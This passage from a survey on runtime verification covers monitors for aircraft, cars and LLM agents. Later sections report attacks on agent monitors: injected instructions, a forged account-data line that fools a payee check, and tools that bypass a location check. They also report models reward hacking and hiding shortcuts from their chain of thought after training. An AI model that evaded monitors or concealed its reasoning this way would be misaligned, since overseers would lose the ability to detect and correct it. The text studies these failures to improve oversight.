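| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 seconds |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 seconds |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

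The monitor's size grows only in proportion to the number of intervals, so it stays small enough to run in an aircraft. The computation happens once, before release, and the reported times are from a laptop. The finest version covers a network with 303 possible outputs. A language model can produce far more, so a designer would have to group them by their effect.

To find out how often the monitor would abort, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran two versions of the network, one more accurate than the other, on 11,108 images from their industry partner. They counted how often each true position led to each estimate and entered these frequencies into a model in PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes. In this model, the monitored system never broke either limit. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the real aircraft would stay within the limits, because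 the PRISM model describes the aircraft in the same way as the model on which the monitor is based.

As runs get longer, the probability that the network violates the assumption approaches 1 for both versions, though much more slowly for the more accurate one. The paper's error rates for one network show how this happens. When the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the estimates lead to the necessary left turn about 74% of the time, and the monitor aborts the other 26%. At the same rates, a run that starts on the centreline has roughly a 50% chance of an abort within ten steps. This calculation treats errors as independent from one image to the next, but they probably cluster, for example on a badly lit stretch.

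At least in the model, these aborts are necessary because the next movement would otherwise break a limit. They mean that the network is not good enough for long runs. In an earlier draft, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that developers judge a network by how often it would cause an abort. The model ends at the abort, before any braking, so engineers need separate evidence that the real aircraft can stop in time.

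### Guards around regions where the network is proved right

The 2018 white paper *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* starts from the network's inputs. Its example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's small neural networks turn five numbers, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, into one of five pieces of steering advice.

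The method takes inputs with known correct answers and groups those that lie close together and share an answer. Each group defines a region with a centre and a radius. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the region, including on untested inputs. For ACAS Xu, it succeeded for 125 regions. For another 52, it could prove only that the network never gives particular wrong answers. This weaker guarantee can be enough if the remaining errors are tolerable, as when a car's network might mistake a green light for yellow but never for red.

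One proved region is centred at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), after scaling the inputs, and has a radius of 0.28. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences across the five input values. For every input in this region, the network correctly outputs "no conflict". The input (0.25, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.40) is 0.13 from the centre, so the proof covers it. The input (0.40, 0.45, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) is 0.35 away. Unless another region contains it, a guard would start a fail-safe action, even though the network might have given the right answer.

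The proofs for the 177 regions exist, but the guards are only a proposal. The white paper does not report what share of possible inputs the regions cover, so it is unclear how often a guard would intervene.

A region guard can act before the system uses the network's output, and it needs no model of the aircraft. But it is hard to see how it would work for a camera. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, and small regions around known images would probably exclude almost everything the camera records in use. The weakest assumption avoids this problem because it concerns only the few outputs that reach the controller.

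### From steering commands to tool calls

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, and requests each one through a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers it impractical at present to verify a whole system that contains a large language model, and treats runtime verification as a complement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, explains that static analysis works only for finite workflows laid out in advance, while realistic agents mostly plan as they go.

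Engineers can still separate the model from the software around it, as with TaxiNet. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proves properties of the scripts and of the code that dispatches tool calls, and treats the language model as an adversary that might output anything. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives machine-checked theorems about the interpreter that calls the model. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves step by step that an agent stays within rules written by people if every action passes a check. That proof assumes the structured request the checker receives matches what the agent intends to do, which is as hard to guarantee as a correct estimate from a camera image.

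*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that a check on tool calls always keeps the sequence of completed actions safe if four conditions hold. Every action with an effect must pass through the check. The system must handle actions one at a time, so that the check works from an up-to-date history. The check must reject every unsafe action, and a rejection must actually stop the action.

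Ferrando also proves a limit similar to that of the TaxiNet monitor without access to the true position. If two histories require different decisions but give the monitor the same information, no monitor with only that information can decide both correctly. For example, if the record of an approval omits which task it was for, the monitor can't distinguish an agent approved for one payment from an agent approved for another. It can refuse the payment in both cases, but then it also refuses a legitimate one.

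In the TaxiNet method, the algorithm derived its rules from a model of how an aircraft moves. There is no comparable model of inboxes, bank accounts and the people who use them, so people wrote the rules for the experiments below. The monitors can enforce those rules but cannot show that the rules are sufficient.

### What experiments with agents have shown

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) tested tool-call monitoring in a simulation of military medical evacuation. One rule is that an aircraft with the protective medical marking must not carry military supplies across the front line. An agent can break this rule in four steps: request the marking, plan a route across the line, amend the cargo list so that the notes mention ammunition, and cross. Each step looks acceptable by itself, so the monitor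 has to combine the aircraft's location, the earlier events and the wording of the notes.

Before a tool call takes effect, the monitor applies it to a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against the rules. If the result breaks a rule, the monitor blocks the real call. Simulating and checking a call took about 5 microseconds on average.

The main experiment used a scripted planner that tries to evacuate a patient as fast as possible and ignores the rules on sharing medical records. Without the monitor, the planner broke the rules in 77% of 400 episodes and delivered the record every time. Adding the monitor prevented all violations but reduced deliveries to 85%. In the 60 failed episodes, the planner could not reach any hospital that the rules allowed, so refusing was the correct outcome. After a refusal, the planner found a permitted solution in about 80% of cases.

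Those figures are weak evidence about language models, because the planner was not one. A smaller test used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with 12 episodes per condition. When an attacker's instruction was present, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor also refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode when there was no attack. The model could try again after a refusal, but this many refusals would make an agent slow to use.

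The most useful finding for an engineer came from attempts to bypass the monitor, which showed that three tools could place a medical record somewhere without passing the location check. An agent could therefore copy a record to a forbidden system even though the rule against it was correct. This violates Ferrando's first condition. The agent could also grant itself the authority that a rule required. The team fixed both problems by adding a test that tries to misuse every tool that can place a record, and by making the monitor log who issued each authority. They do not claim to have found every way around the monitor.

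The simulation also gives the monitor direct access to the state of the world, which TaxiNet's monitor lacks. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with poorer information by replaying recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and other content that an agent reads. Five general rules required approval before risky actions, such as deleting data or sending money. On runs of GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

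The false alarms occurred because AgentDojo gives the user no opportunity to approve anything, so the monitor could only flag every risky type of action. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues then tried a narrower rule for bank transfers, which raises an alarm only if the payee did not appear earlier in the account data. Alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 11 to 6 out of 25, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%.

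The narrower rule depends on records that an attacker can influence. The team added one line that looked like an entry in the account data, and the monitor then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup that the agent had made. This blocked the attack completely, with no loss of detection and no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get their account accepted.

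With the general rules, the alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could stop both groups of attacks, but one that only reads logs would be too late for the second.

### What remains a proposal

These experiments concern software tools, but the October 2026 research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes the same division on a larger scale, for robots and vehicles that use large AI models. The AI model would turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, and engineers would verify the software that uses this description. They would derive monitors from the verified properties and use a simpler, verified controller as the fallback.

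Parts of this design exist. Researchers have verified small neural controllers together with models of the machines they control, for example in an emergency braking system, and others have built controllers that switch over when a prediction shows danger. The agenda reports no experiment with the complete design, and it identifies the AI model's description of the road as the weak point. If that description omits a pedestrian, the verified software will correctly compute a response for an empty road, and a monitor that reads the same description will not raise an alarm.

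## What if an assumption cannot be observed directly?

A proof may show that an underwater vehicle will keep a safe distance from a pipeline as long as it starts in a suitable position, its sonar errors stay small and its fins work. The vehicle can't sense any of these conditions directly and has only sonar readings, each of which combines the true distance with an unknown error. The problem is harder for developers of language models, who often assume that the reasoning a model writes before it acts reflects what it does, because no instrument measures whether that is true.

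A monitor that cannot observe an assumption directly has to work with evidence that fits more than one state of the world. Researchers call this partial observability. TaxiNet's monitor, from the previous section, is one example because it receives only the network's estimates. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), present the whole field as a problem of partial information.

### The price of ambiguous evidence

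Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on any such monitor. Imagine one that decides whether an aircraft may land. Landing is safe if the runway is clear and unsafe if a vehicle is on it. Let α be the probability that the monitor approves an unsafe landing and β the probability that it refuses a safe one. Let δ measure how well the observations separate the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. Then:

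α + β + δ ≥ 1

On a clear runway, the monitor approves with probability 1 − β. With a vehicle present, the observations differ by only δ, so the probability of approval falls by at most δ. If haze reduces δ to 0.3 and the operator accepts a 1% risk of approving an unsafe landing, the monitor must refuse at least 69% of safe landings. Better processing of the same images cannot raise δ, though a second camera might.

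Retries make an uncertain check weaker. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, with independent errors. Wan and colleagues calculate that a planner has a 40% chance of getting at least one unsafe proposal approved if it submits ten, and a 92% chance if it submits fifty. This can happen without malice, because AI agents routinely try again after a refusal. To prevent it, the monitor can work out the full set of permitted actions from its own evidence and limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. Retries then can't raise the risk of approving an unsafe action above that limit.

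### Turning assumptions into probabilities

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) replaces the monitor's yes-or-no verdict with a probability. Engineers first verify the system under a set of assumptions and write down which combination of them guarantees safety, for example that *A*₁ and *A*₂ both hold. They then build a separate monitor for each assumption, which estimates the probability that it holds given the observations so far. Finally, they combine these estimates into a single confidence that the proof still applies. Monitoring the assumptions separately helps because standard estimation techniques can often handle each one even when nobody knows how to monitor the combined condition directly.

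The method needs assumptions that are both sufficient and safety-relevant. An assumption is sufficient if the verification succeeds under it. It is safety-relevant up to a bound *e* if the probability that the system stays safe when the assumption fails is at most *e*.

An assumption can be sufficient to prove safety and still be useless to monitor, like the assumption of perfect sensors in the simplest water tank model. To find better assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues divided the possible starting states and noise levels into small boxes and tried to verify each one. Their assumption was that the system would fall within one of the boxes where the proof succeeded. In their two case studies, the system stayed safe in only 18% and 6% of the cases where the assumptions failed, so most alarms triggered by a real violation would have been justified.

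The probabilities also have to be calibrated. Among all the moments when a monitor reports 0.9, the assumption should hold about 90% of the time. For a monitor *M* of an assumption *A*, the expected calibration error is the average gap between the two:

ECE = E[ |Pr(*A* | *M*) − *M*| ]

The conservative calibration error counts only overconfidence and takes the worst case over all outputs *p*:

CCE = max over *p* of [ *p* − Pr(*A* | *M* = *p*) ]

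If a monitor outputs 0.9 half of the time and 0.6 the other half, and the assumption holds in 85% of the first group and 70% of the second, the expected error is 0.075, the average of 0.05 and 0.10. The conservative error is 0.05, because the monitor is overconfident only when it outputs 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the conservative error because missed alarms are unsafe, unlike false alarms. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in either direction, which is 0.10 here.

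To reduce these errors, engineers fit two parameters that rescale each monitor's output, and they can make the fit penalize overconfidence more heavily. For the fit, they have to run the monitor during development on data in which they know whether the assumption held. They usually know this from a simulator or from better instruments than the deployed system will carry.

### Why 0.9 and 0.8 guarantee only 0.45

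If both assumptions must hold and they are independent, the obvious way to combine the confidences is to multiply them. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Now suppose that each monitor has a maximum calibration error of 0.05. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that when the product is *x* and the errors are at most *e*₁ and *e*₂, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least:

max(0, *x* − *e*₁) × max(0, *x* − *e*₂)

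For 0.72, this is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45. A designer who set the trigger at "below 0.7" would let the system keep running with a guaranteed probability below 0.5.

The bound is so low because it uses only the product. A product of 0.72 could come from 0.9 and 0.8 or from 0.72 and 1. From the product alone, we know only that neither confidence is below 0.72, so neither assumption has a probability below 0.67. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound would be only 0.52. An engineer who keeps the two confidences separate could argue for 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, under similar independence conditions, so the individual values are worth logging along with the product.

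The bound depends on these conditions:

- Once the combined confidence is known, whether one assumption holds gives no further information about the other.
- Each monitor's output already contains everything that the combined confidence could reveal about its own assumption.

A separate bound on the expected calibration error also requires that knowing the combined confidence does not make the individual outputs more variable. Ruchkin and colleagues report that, in their case studies, the first condition was approximately true and the variability condition always held.

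They describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. But the effect of a shared cause depends on how the safety argument combines the assumptions. Suppose two assumptions hold 90% and 80% of the time, and the argument needs both. If they are independent, both hold 72% of the time. If a single cause, such as silt in the water, causes every violation of the first and also violates the second, both hold 80% of the time, so the 72% estimate is too pessimistic. The estimate is too optimistic if the violations never coincide, since both then hold only 70% of the time.

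This reverses when the argument requires only one of two sensors to work. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. With the shared cause, both fail 10% of the time, so multiplying the probabilities would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

A shared cause can also break the second condition by affecting the monitors. In the underwater vehicle below, one monitor estimates the position using a model of how the vehicle moves, and the other checks whether recent readings fit that model. If a fin sticks, the second monitor's alarm is also a reason to distrust the first, but the product of their confidences still includes the first monitor's confidence in full.

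### Results for a car and an underwater vehicle

The first case study is a standard simulated test in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill within 110 steps. It must first drive up the opposite slope to gather enough speed. A neural network controls the car, using noisy estimates of its position and speed. *A*₁ is the assumption that the starting position and the noise fall in the region where the proof succeeded. *A*₂ is the assumption that the car moves according to the model for the less steep of two possible hills.

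The car can't measure the noise or the steepness, so the monitor for *A*₁ starts with many random guesses about the starting position and the noise, gives more weight to those that fit the observations, and reports the share of the total weight held by guesses that satisfy the assumption. The monitor for *A*₂ tests whether any permitted version of the model could have produced the last six observations. The data came from 2,002 runs.

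In the second, a simulated underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. *A*₁ concerns the vehicle's current position and heading, and *A*₂ its movement and sensor errors. On average, a fin got stuck in a third of the 194 runs and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The area under the curve is the probability that a monitor assigns a higher confidence to a randomly chosen moment from a safe run than to one from an unsafe run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Overconfidence is the conservative calibration error, measured against actual safety.

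| Monitor | Car: area under curve | Car: overconfidence | Vehicle: area under curve | Vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| *A*₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors helped the car most. For the vehicle, the position monitor alone separated safe from unsafe moments almost as well as the combination, which mainly reduced overconfidence. Logistic regression, which learns how to weigh the two outputs, was better calibrated than their product for the vehicle and much less overconfident for the car. However, it needs data from both monitors running together, while the product lets separate teams build and calibrate their monitors independently.

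Penalizing overconfidence during calibration eliminated the product's overconfidence at every level for the vehicle, but raised its average error against safety from 0.11 to 0.31. The penalty made almost no difference for the car. The monitor for *A*₂ became more cautious on average but less cautious in its predictions above 90%, which are the ones most likely to keep a system running when it should stop. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning instead of relying on them alone to determine whether the system is safe.

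Their bounds cover only two assumptions. The product of the monitors' confidences also shrinks as assumptions are added. Ten monitors that each report 0.95 give a combined confidence of 0.60, even though none has detected anything unusual.

### Learning how the hidden state behaves

The monitors above started from equations of motion. Without good equations, engineers can learn a model from simulated runs, such as a hidden Markov model. This describes a system that moves between states the monitor cannot observe directly, where each state has its own probabilities of producing different observations. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate how likely each state is, then uses those probabilities to calculate the risk of a violation within a given number of steps.

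A model learned from simulations is least reliable for rare events. Suppose that in ten simulated runs, a truck waiting beside a runway drove onto it once. An ordinary model would put the probability at 10%, although ten runs are very little evidence. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a range for each probability instead, perhaps 2% to 40% here. The monitor then uses whichever values within the ranges give the highest risk. More data narrows the ranges, so the method collects further samples mainly where the highest and lowest risk estimates are far apart.

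Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one, which makes the best possible estimates from the same observations. In a simulation of two robots, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the version with ranges almost always overestimated it. In a small airport landing scenario, the overestimates caused few extra false alarms. The version with ranges took longer to compute, about 20 milliseconds compared with 1.8 in one test.

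The method assumes that engineers have listed the right state variables. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a toy model based on Snakes and Ladders, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk, and it was no longer guaranteed to approach the ideal monitor with enough data. In the largest airport scenarios, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one. Camera-based monitors similarly depend on state information. The monitor in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) never observes the physical state at runtime, but its developers calibrate it on recorded episodes that include the true state.

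### When the signal is a model's written reasoning

For a language model, there may be no such recording. Many models write a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act, and a second model can read it for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a promising but imperfect safeguard and warned that it may be fragile. Developers still depend on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the ability to monitor models as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, and written reasoning as one of the things the company has relied on to monitor them.

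The assumption is that the model's reasoning stays connected to its behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may not preserve that connection. Training rewards reasoning that leads to a high-scoring output, whether or not it includes what a monitor would need to know, so that information can disappear without any loss in performance.

In older models, researchers could observe cases where the written reasoning did not produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) measured how often models justified an answer after the fact, and found rates from 13% for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04% for Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning mode on. The 0.04% rate is encouraging, but it describes one model in one kind of test, before any further training.

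Google has described a case in which training broke the connection. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning during one training run. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

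Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, so a monitor that counted them would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could therefore have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

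### Measuring what the reasoning depends on

Nobody can directly observe whether a model's reasoning is honest, but developers can split that assumption into parts and test those, much as Ruchkin and colleagues do for vehicles. One part that OpenAI measures is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, since a model that can do this has less need to put its plans into text. The other is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, since a model that can do this could leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

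In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the reassuring finding that leading models had little ability to control their chains of thought. By November, OpenAI had found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase control. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

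The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

A developer can also release a model before anyone has thought to test the relevant property. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at release because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

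Further training can restore some of the signal. Anwar and colleagues first trained a small model to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating from a monitor. They identified the cheating with separate tests that the model had not seen, and found that the monitor caught only 1.4% of it. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict, and penalized it for changing which outputs followed from a given piece of reasoning, so that it could not easily invent a private code. After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they rewarded only longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9%. Even with the more effective method, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating.

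### Checking the monitor itself

A monitor that reads reasoning therefore relies on an assumption of its own, and so does one that estimates a vehicle's position. Engineers can add these assumptions to the monitoring list. Ruchkin and colleagues describe monitoring the assumptions of other monitors as a long-term goal, and the Gemini run suggests what such a check could look like.

An assumption that cannot be observed directly needs to be checked with evidence that does not come from the model's reasoning. Google detected the problem by also examining the solutions, and Anwar and colleagues detected it using the unseen tests. After release, a developer could examine a random sample of completed tasks for shortcuts and record what share of them were not mentioned in the reasoning. If that share was 11% in testing before release and is 36% in the sample, the reasoning monitor is less reliable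 than stated in the safety case, and the developer should rely more on checks of the model's actions until someone finds the cause. The sample must be large enough to contain a fair number of shortcuts, which could mean examining thousands of tasks if shortcuts are rare.

Some changes should prompt a new test even without such evidence. After a change in architecture or further training, the old calibration no longer applies because it was done on a different model. Much shorter reasoning can also be a warning sign. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training models to reason more briefly usually left monitorability intact, but that where monitorability fell, the loss depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the original model's. The ratio of the new length to the original is easy to track, and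 a large drop in it is a reason to repeat the tests, though it doesn't prove that the monitor has failed.

The repeated tests will give misleading results if the model can recognise them and behaves differently in real use. Checks on real outcomes avoid that problem, but they find a shortcut only after the model has taken it. The developer can use these checks to correct the estimate of how much the reasoning monitor misses, but not to replace it where a single missed action would do serious harm.

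## How can a safety argument or hazard analysis be turned into a list of monitors?

Formal proofs usually cover only a few parts of a system. For the rest, engineers rely on test results, design reviews, maintenance plans and expert judgement, and they combine all of this into a safety case. Rushby wanted to derive the conditions to monitor from the safety case, and later researchers worked out how to do this claim by claim.

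A safety case contains claims, evidence, context and assumptions. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car detects pedestrians reliably enough". Engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. The context states where the claims apply, for example on which roads and in what weather. The assumptions are statements the argument relies on without proving them. Many engineers draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard diagram format, with the broadest claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

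### From a claim to a trigger

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, ask what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each element of the tree. They record each answer as a challenge, then name the counter-evidence, an observation that would show the challenge to be true. For each piece of counter-evidence, they define what to observe, how to judge it and when to act.

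Their example is a self-driving car with a component that detects objects in camera images. The safety case claims that this component meets its safety requirement. In support, it claims that the component passed its tests, that the test cases cover the conditions in which the car will drive, and that the developers followed a sound process. Three of the nine rows in their table look like this, with the challenged claim added:

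| Claim | Counter-evidence | Signal | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component meets its safety requirement | Performance in operation | Pedestrians missed across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in testing |
| The test cases cover the conditions of use | Conditions observed in operation | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images outside the test distribution |
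| The developers built the component soundly | A software update | Version of the detection software | Whether the software has changed | An unapproved version is running |

For the first row, suppose the component missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and the requirement allows 3. A trigger 10% above the test result is 2.2. Small variations raise no alarm, and engineers can investigate a larger rise while the car still meets its requirement. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy chose 10% because performance in testing was comfortably better than required. If the requirement allowed only 2.1 misses, the car would already be in breach when the alarm went off. The percentage therefore has to depend on the margin between the test result and the requirement for each claim, and the fleet has to drive enough miles to reveal such a small rise.

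Misses are harder to count because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian has no record of one. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave the counting method open. A laser sensor (lidar) might detect some of the missed pedestrians, and people who review recordings might find others. If these checks find only half of the misses, a true rate of 2 looks like 1, and the alarm goes off only when the true rate exceeds 4.4, far above the requirement. Engineers can avoid this by measuring the test rate with the same imperfect checks, which lowers the trigger to 1.1 observed misses.

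The second row needs more work before anyone could program it. The monitor has to compare combinations of properties, at least those likely to affect detection. The simplest version checks each property separately, for example whether the image is darker than any test image, so it would miss untested combinations. If the team tested only dark dry roads and bright wet roads, a dark wet road would pass the checks for both darkness and wetness.

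The software version is much easier to monitor, because the car can read it exactly before it starts driving. The trigger is justified even if the new version detects pedestrians better, because the test results and the design review describe the old one.

The other six rows cover modifications to the vehicle, software bug reports, incident reports, a camera calibration more than six months old, camera drift beyond the design assumption, and a lidar that stops sending data. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count all of these signals as runtime monitors, even though several are records that people keep. The signals differ greatly in how soon they need a response. A car may need to respond to a lidar failure within moments, while an overdue calibration can probably wait for a workshop appointment.

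### After the trigger

Suppose the fleet's rate of missed pedestrians rises to 2.3 per 1,000 miles. In the next step, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call impact assessment, the safety team looks for every part of the argument that depends on the challenged claim and considers possible explanations. The cars may be driving in conditions that the tests did not include, a subsystem may be performing worse than expected, or someone may have set the trigger wrongly. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region.

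Suppose the extra misses come from one foggy city. The team can try to rebut the counter-evidence by arguing, for example, that lidar detected the pedestrians the cameras missed, or that such fog is unlikely to return. It then records the rebuttal in the safety case.

A rebuttal can add assumptions that need their own monitors. If the camera's misses in fog are tolerable because of the lidar, a car whose lidar fails in fog should stop, even if a lidar failure was previously a minor fault. If the misses are tolerable because such fog is rare, someone has to track how often it occurs.

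If the team finds no good rebuttal, it has to act. It could keep the cars out of fog or lower their speed, and state this restriction at the top of the safety case until engineers fix the problem. In an extreme case, it would ground the fleet.

This procedure records a reason for every monitor. A reviewer who suspects a gap can go through the argument and ask why a particular claim has no monitor. But it cannot find a claim that the argument omits, and it depends on engineers to foresee what could go wrong. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the car as an illustration and report no field trial. They leave to future research case studies by independent engineers and any measurement of how well the resulting monitors work.

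### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a similar link between measurements and claims. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard prescribes the topics that a safety case must address, including the use of safety performance indicators.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. A camera's 1% miss rate is a measurement but not yet an SPI, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors and where it drives. Smooth cornering matters to passengers, but it is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

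When the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The 10% trigger above doesn't meet this stricter condition for the claim that the car meets its requirement, because at 2.3 misses the car has crossed the trigger of 2.2 but still meets a requirement of 3. The trigger would be an indicator for a different claim, that the component performs about as well in operation as it did in testing. Engineers may want both thresholds, the lower to start an investigation and the higher to restrict the cars.

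An indicator also differs from a monitor that can stop an individual car. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident does not disprove that claim, because it may be the one the safety case allows. Only data from the whole fleet can show whether incidents are too frequent, and by then an individual car may have no useful action to take.

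Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that UL 4600 requires developers to use leading indicators, such as unexpected fail-safe activations, which can rise before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators, such as collisions, which record harm that has already happened, are not enough on their own. The standard also highly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the lagging indicators' later results, and recalibrating the leading indicators accordingly.

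Even a complete set of indicators can miss a problem. A crossed threshold means that the claim is false, but a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal. For example, a car could detect every adult and miss small children too rarely to affect the overall rate. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can measure, so Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators that check the other indicators:

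- If an accident happens and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the set has a gap.
- If an indicator for a high-level claim crosses its threshold but none of those below it does, the set has a gap that engineers may be able to close before an accident.
- If new violations arrive before the team has finished analysing earlier ones of the same type, the team is overloaded and needs to take immediate precautions.
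- If violations continue after a fix, the fix did not work.

Ratiu and colleagues have not yet tested these indicators in practice. The last two seem especially useful because they show whether people are dealing with the alarms, and they need only dates from the developer's own records.

Many teams lack the written safety requirements that this process depends on. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues found no testable safety specification in the design documents of most of the robots and vehicles they tested. One system did have a specification, and 22 of the 27 bugs they found in it showed up only because they checked safety properties as well as software crashes. For other systems, they took simple properties from the documentation, such as speed limits and how often a component should send messages.

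The testers used these checks to find bugs, but many of them could run while a robot is in use. They still have to be written carefully. The ArduPilot drone software kept a drone's speed within the limit in each of two perpendicular directions while its overall speed was too high. With a limit of 10 metres per second, a drone moving at 8 metres per second in both directions is travelling at about 11.3.

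In another robot, Zizyte and colleagues found that the arm could hit the robot's own body. They reported this to the developers, who did not fix it. The collision later happened in use and damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair. A known failure like this belongs on the monitoring list even if no claim in the safety case covers it.

### Choosing what, where and when from a hazard analysis

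A safety case may not be complete until late in development, but a hazard analysis can suggest monitors while engineers are still designing the system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that covers harm caused by interactions between components, even when no component has failed. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used STPA to choose monitors for an automatic emergency braking system.

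They began with the losses to prevent, such as an injury in a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as being too close to an object ahead. They then drew a diagram of which component controls which, and looked for commands that would be unsafe. In one scenario, the speed controller keeps accelerating while the emergency system brakes. The speed controller is supposed to release the throttle when it receives a status signal that braking has begun, and three things could prevent this:

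| Cause | Location of the monitor | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the signal | Speed controller | If the signal shows braking, the throttle is released |
| The signal arrives late | Network between the controllers | Messages arrive within a set time of each other |
| The braking controller brakes without updating the signal | Braking controller | If the car is slowing sharply, the signal shows braking |

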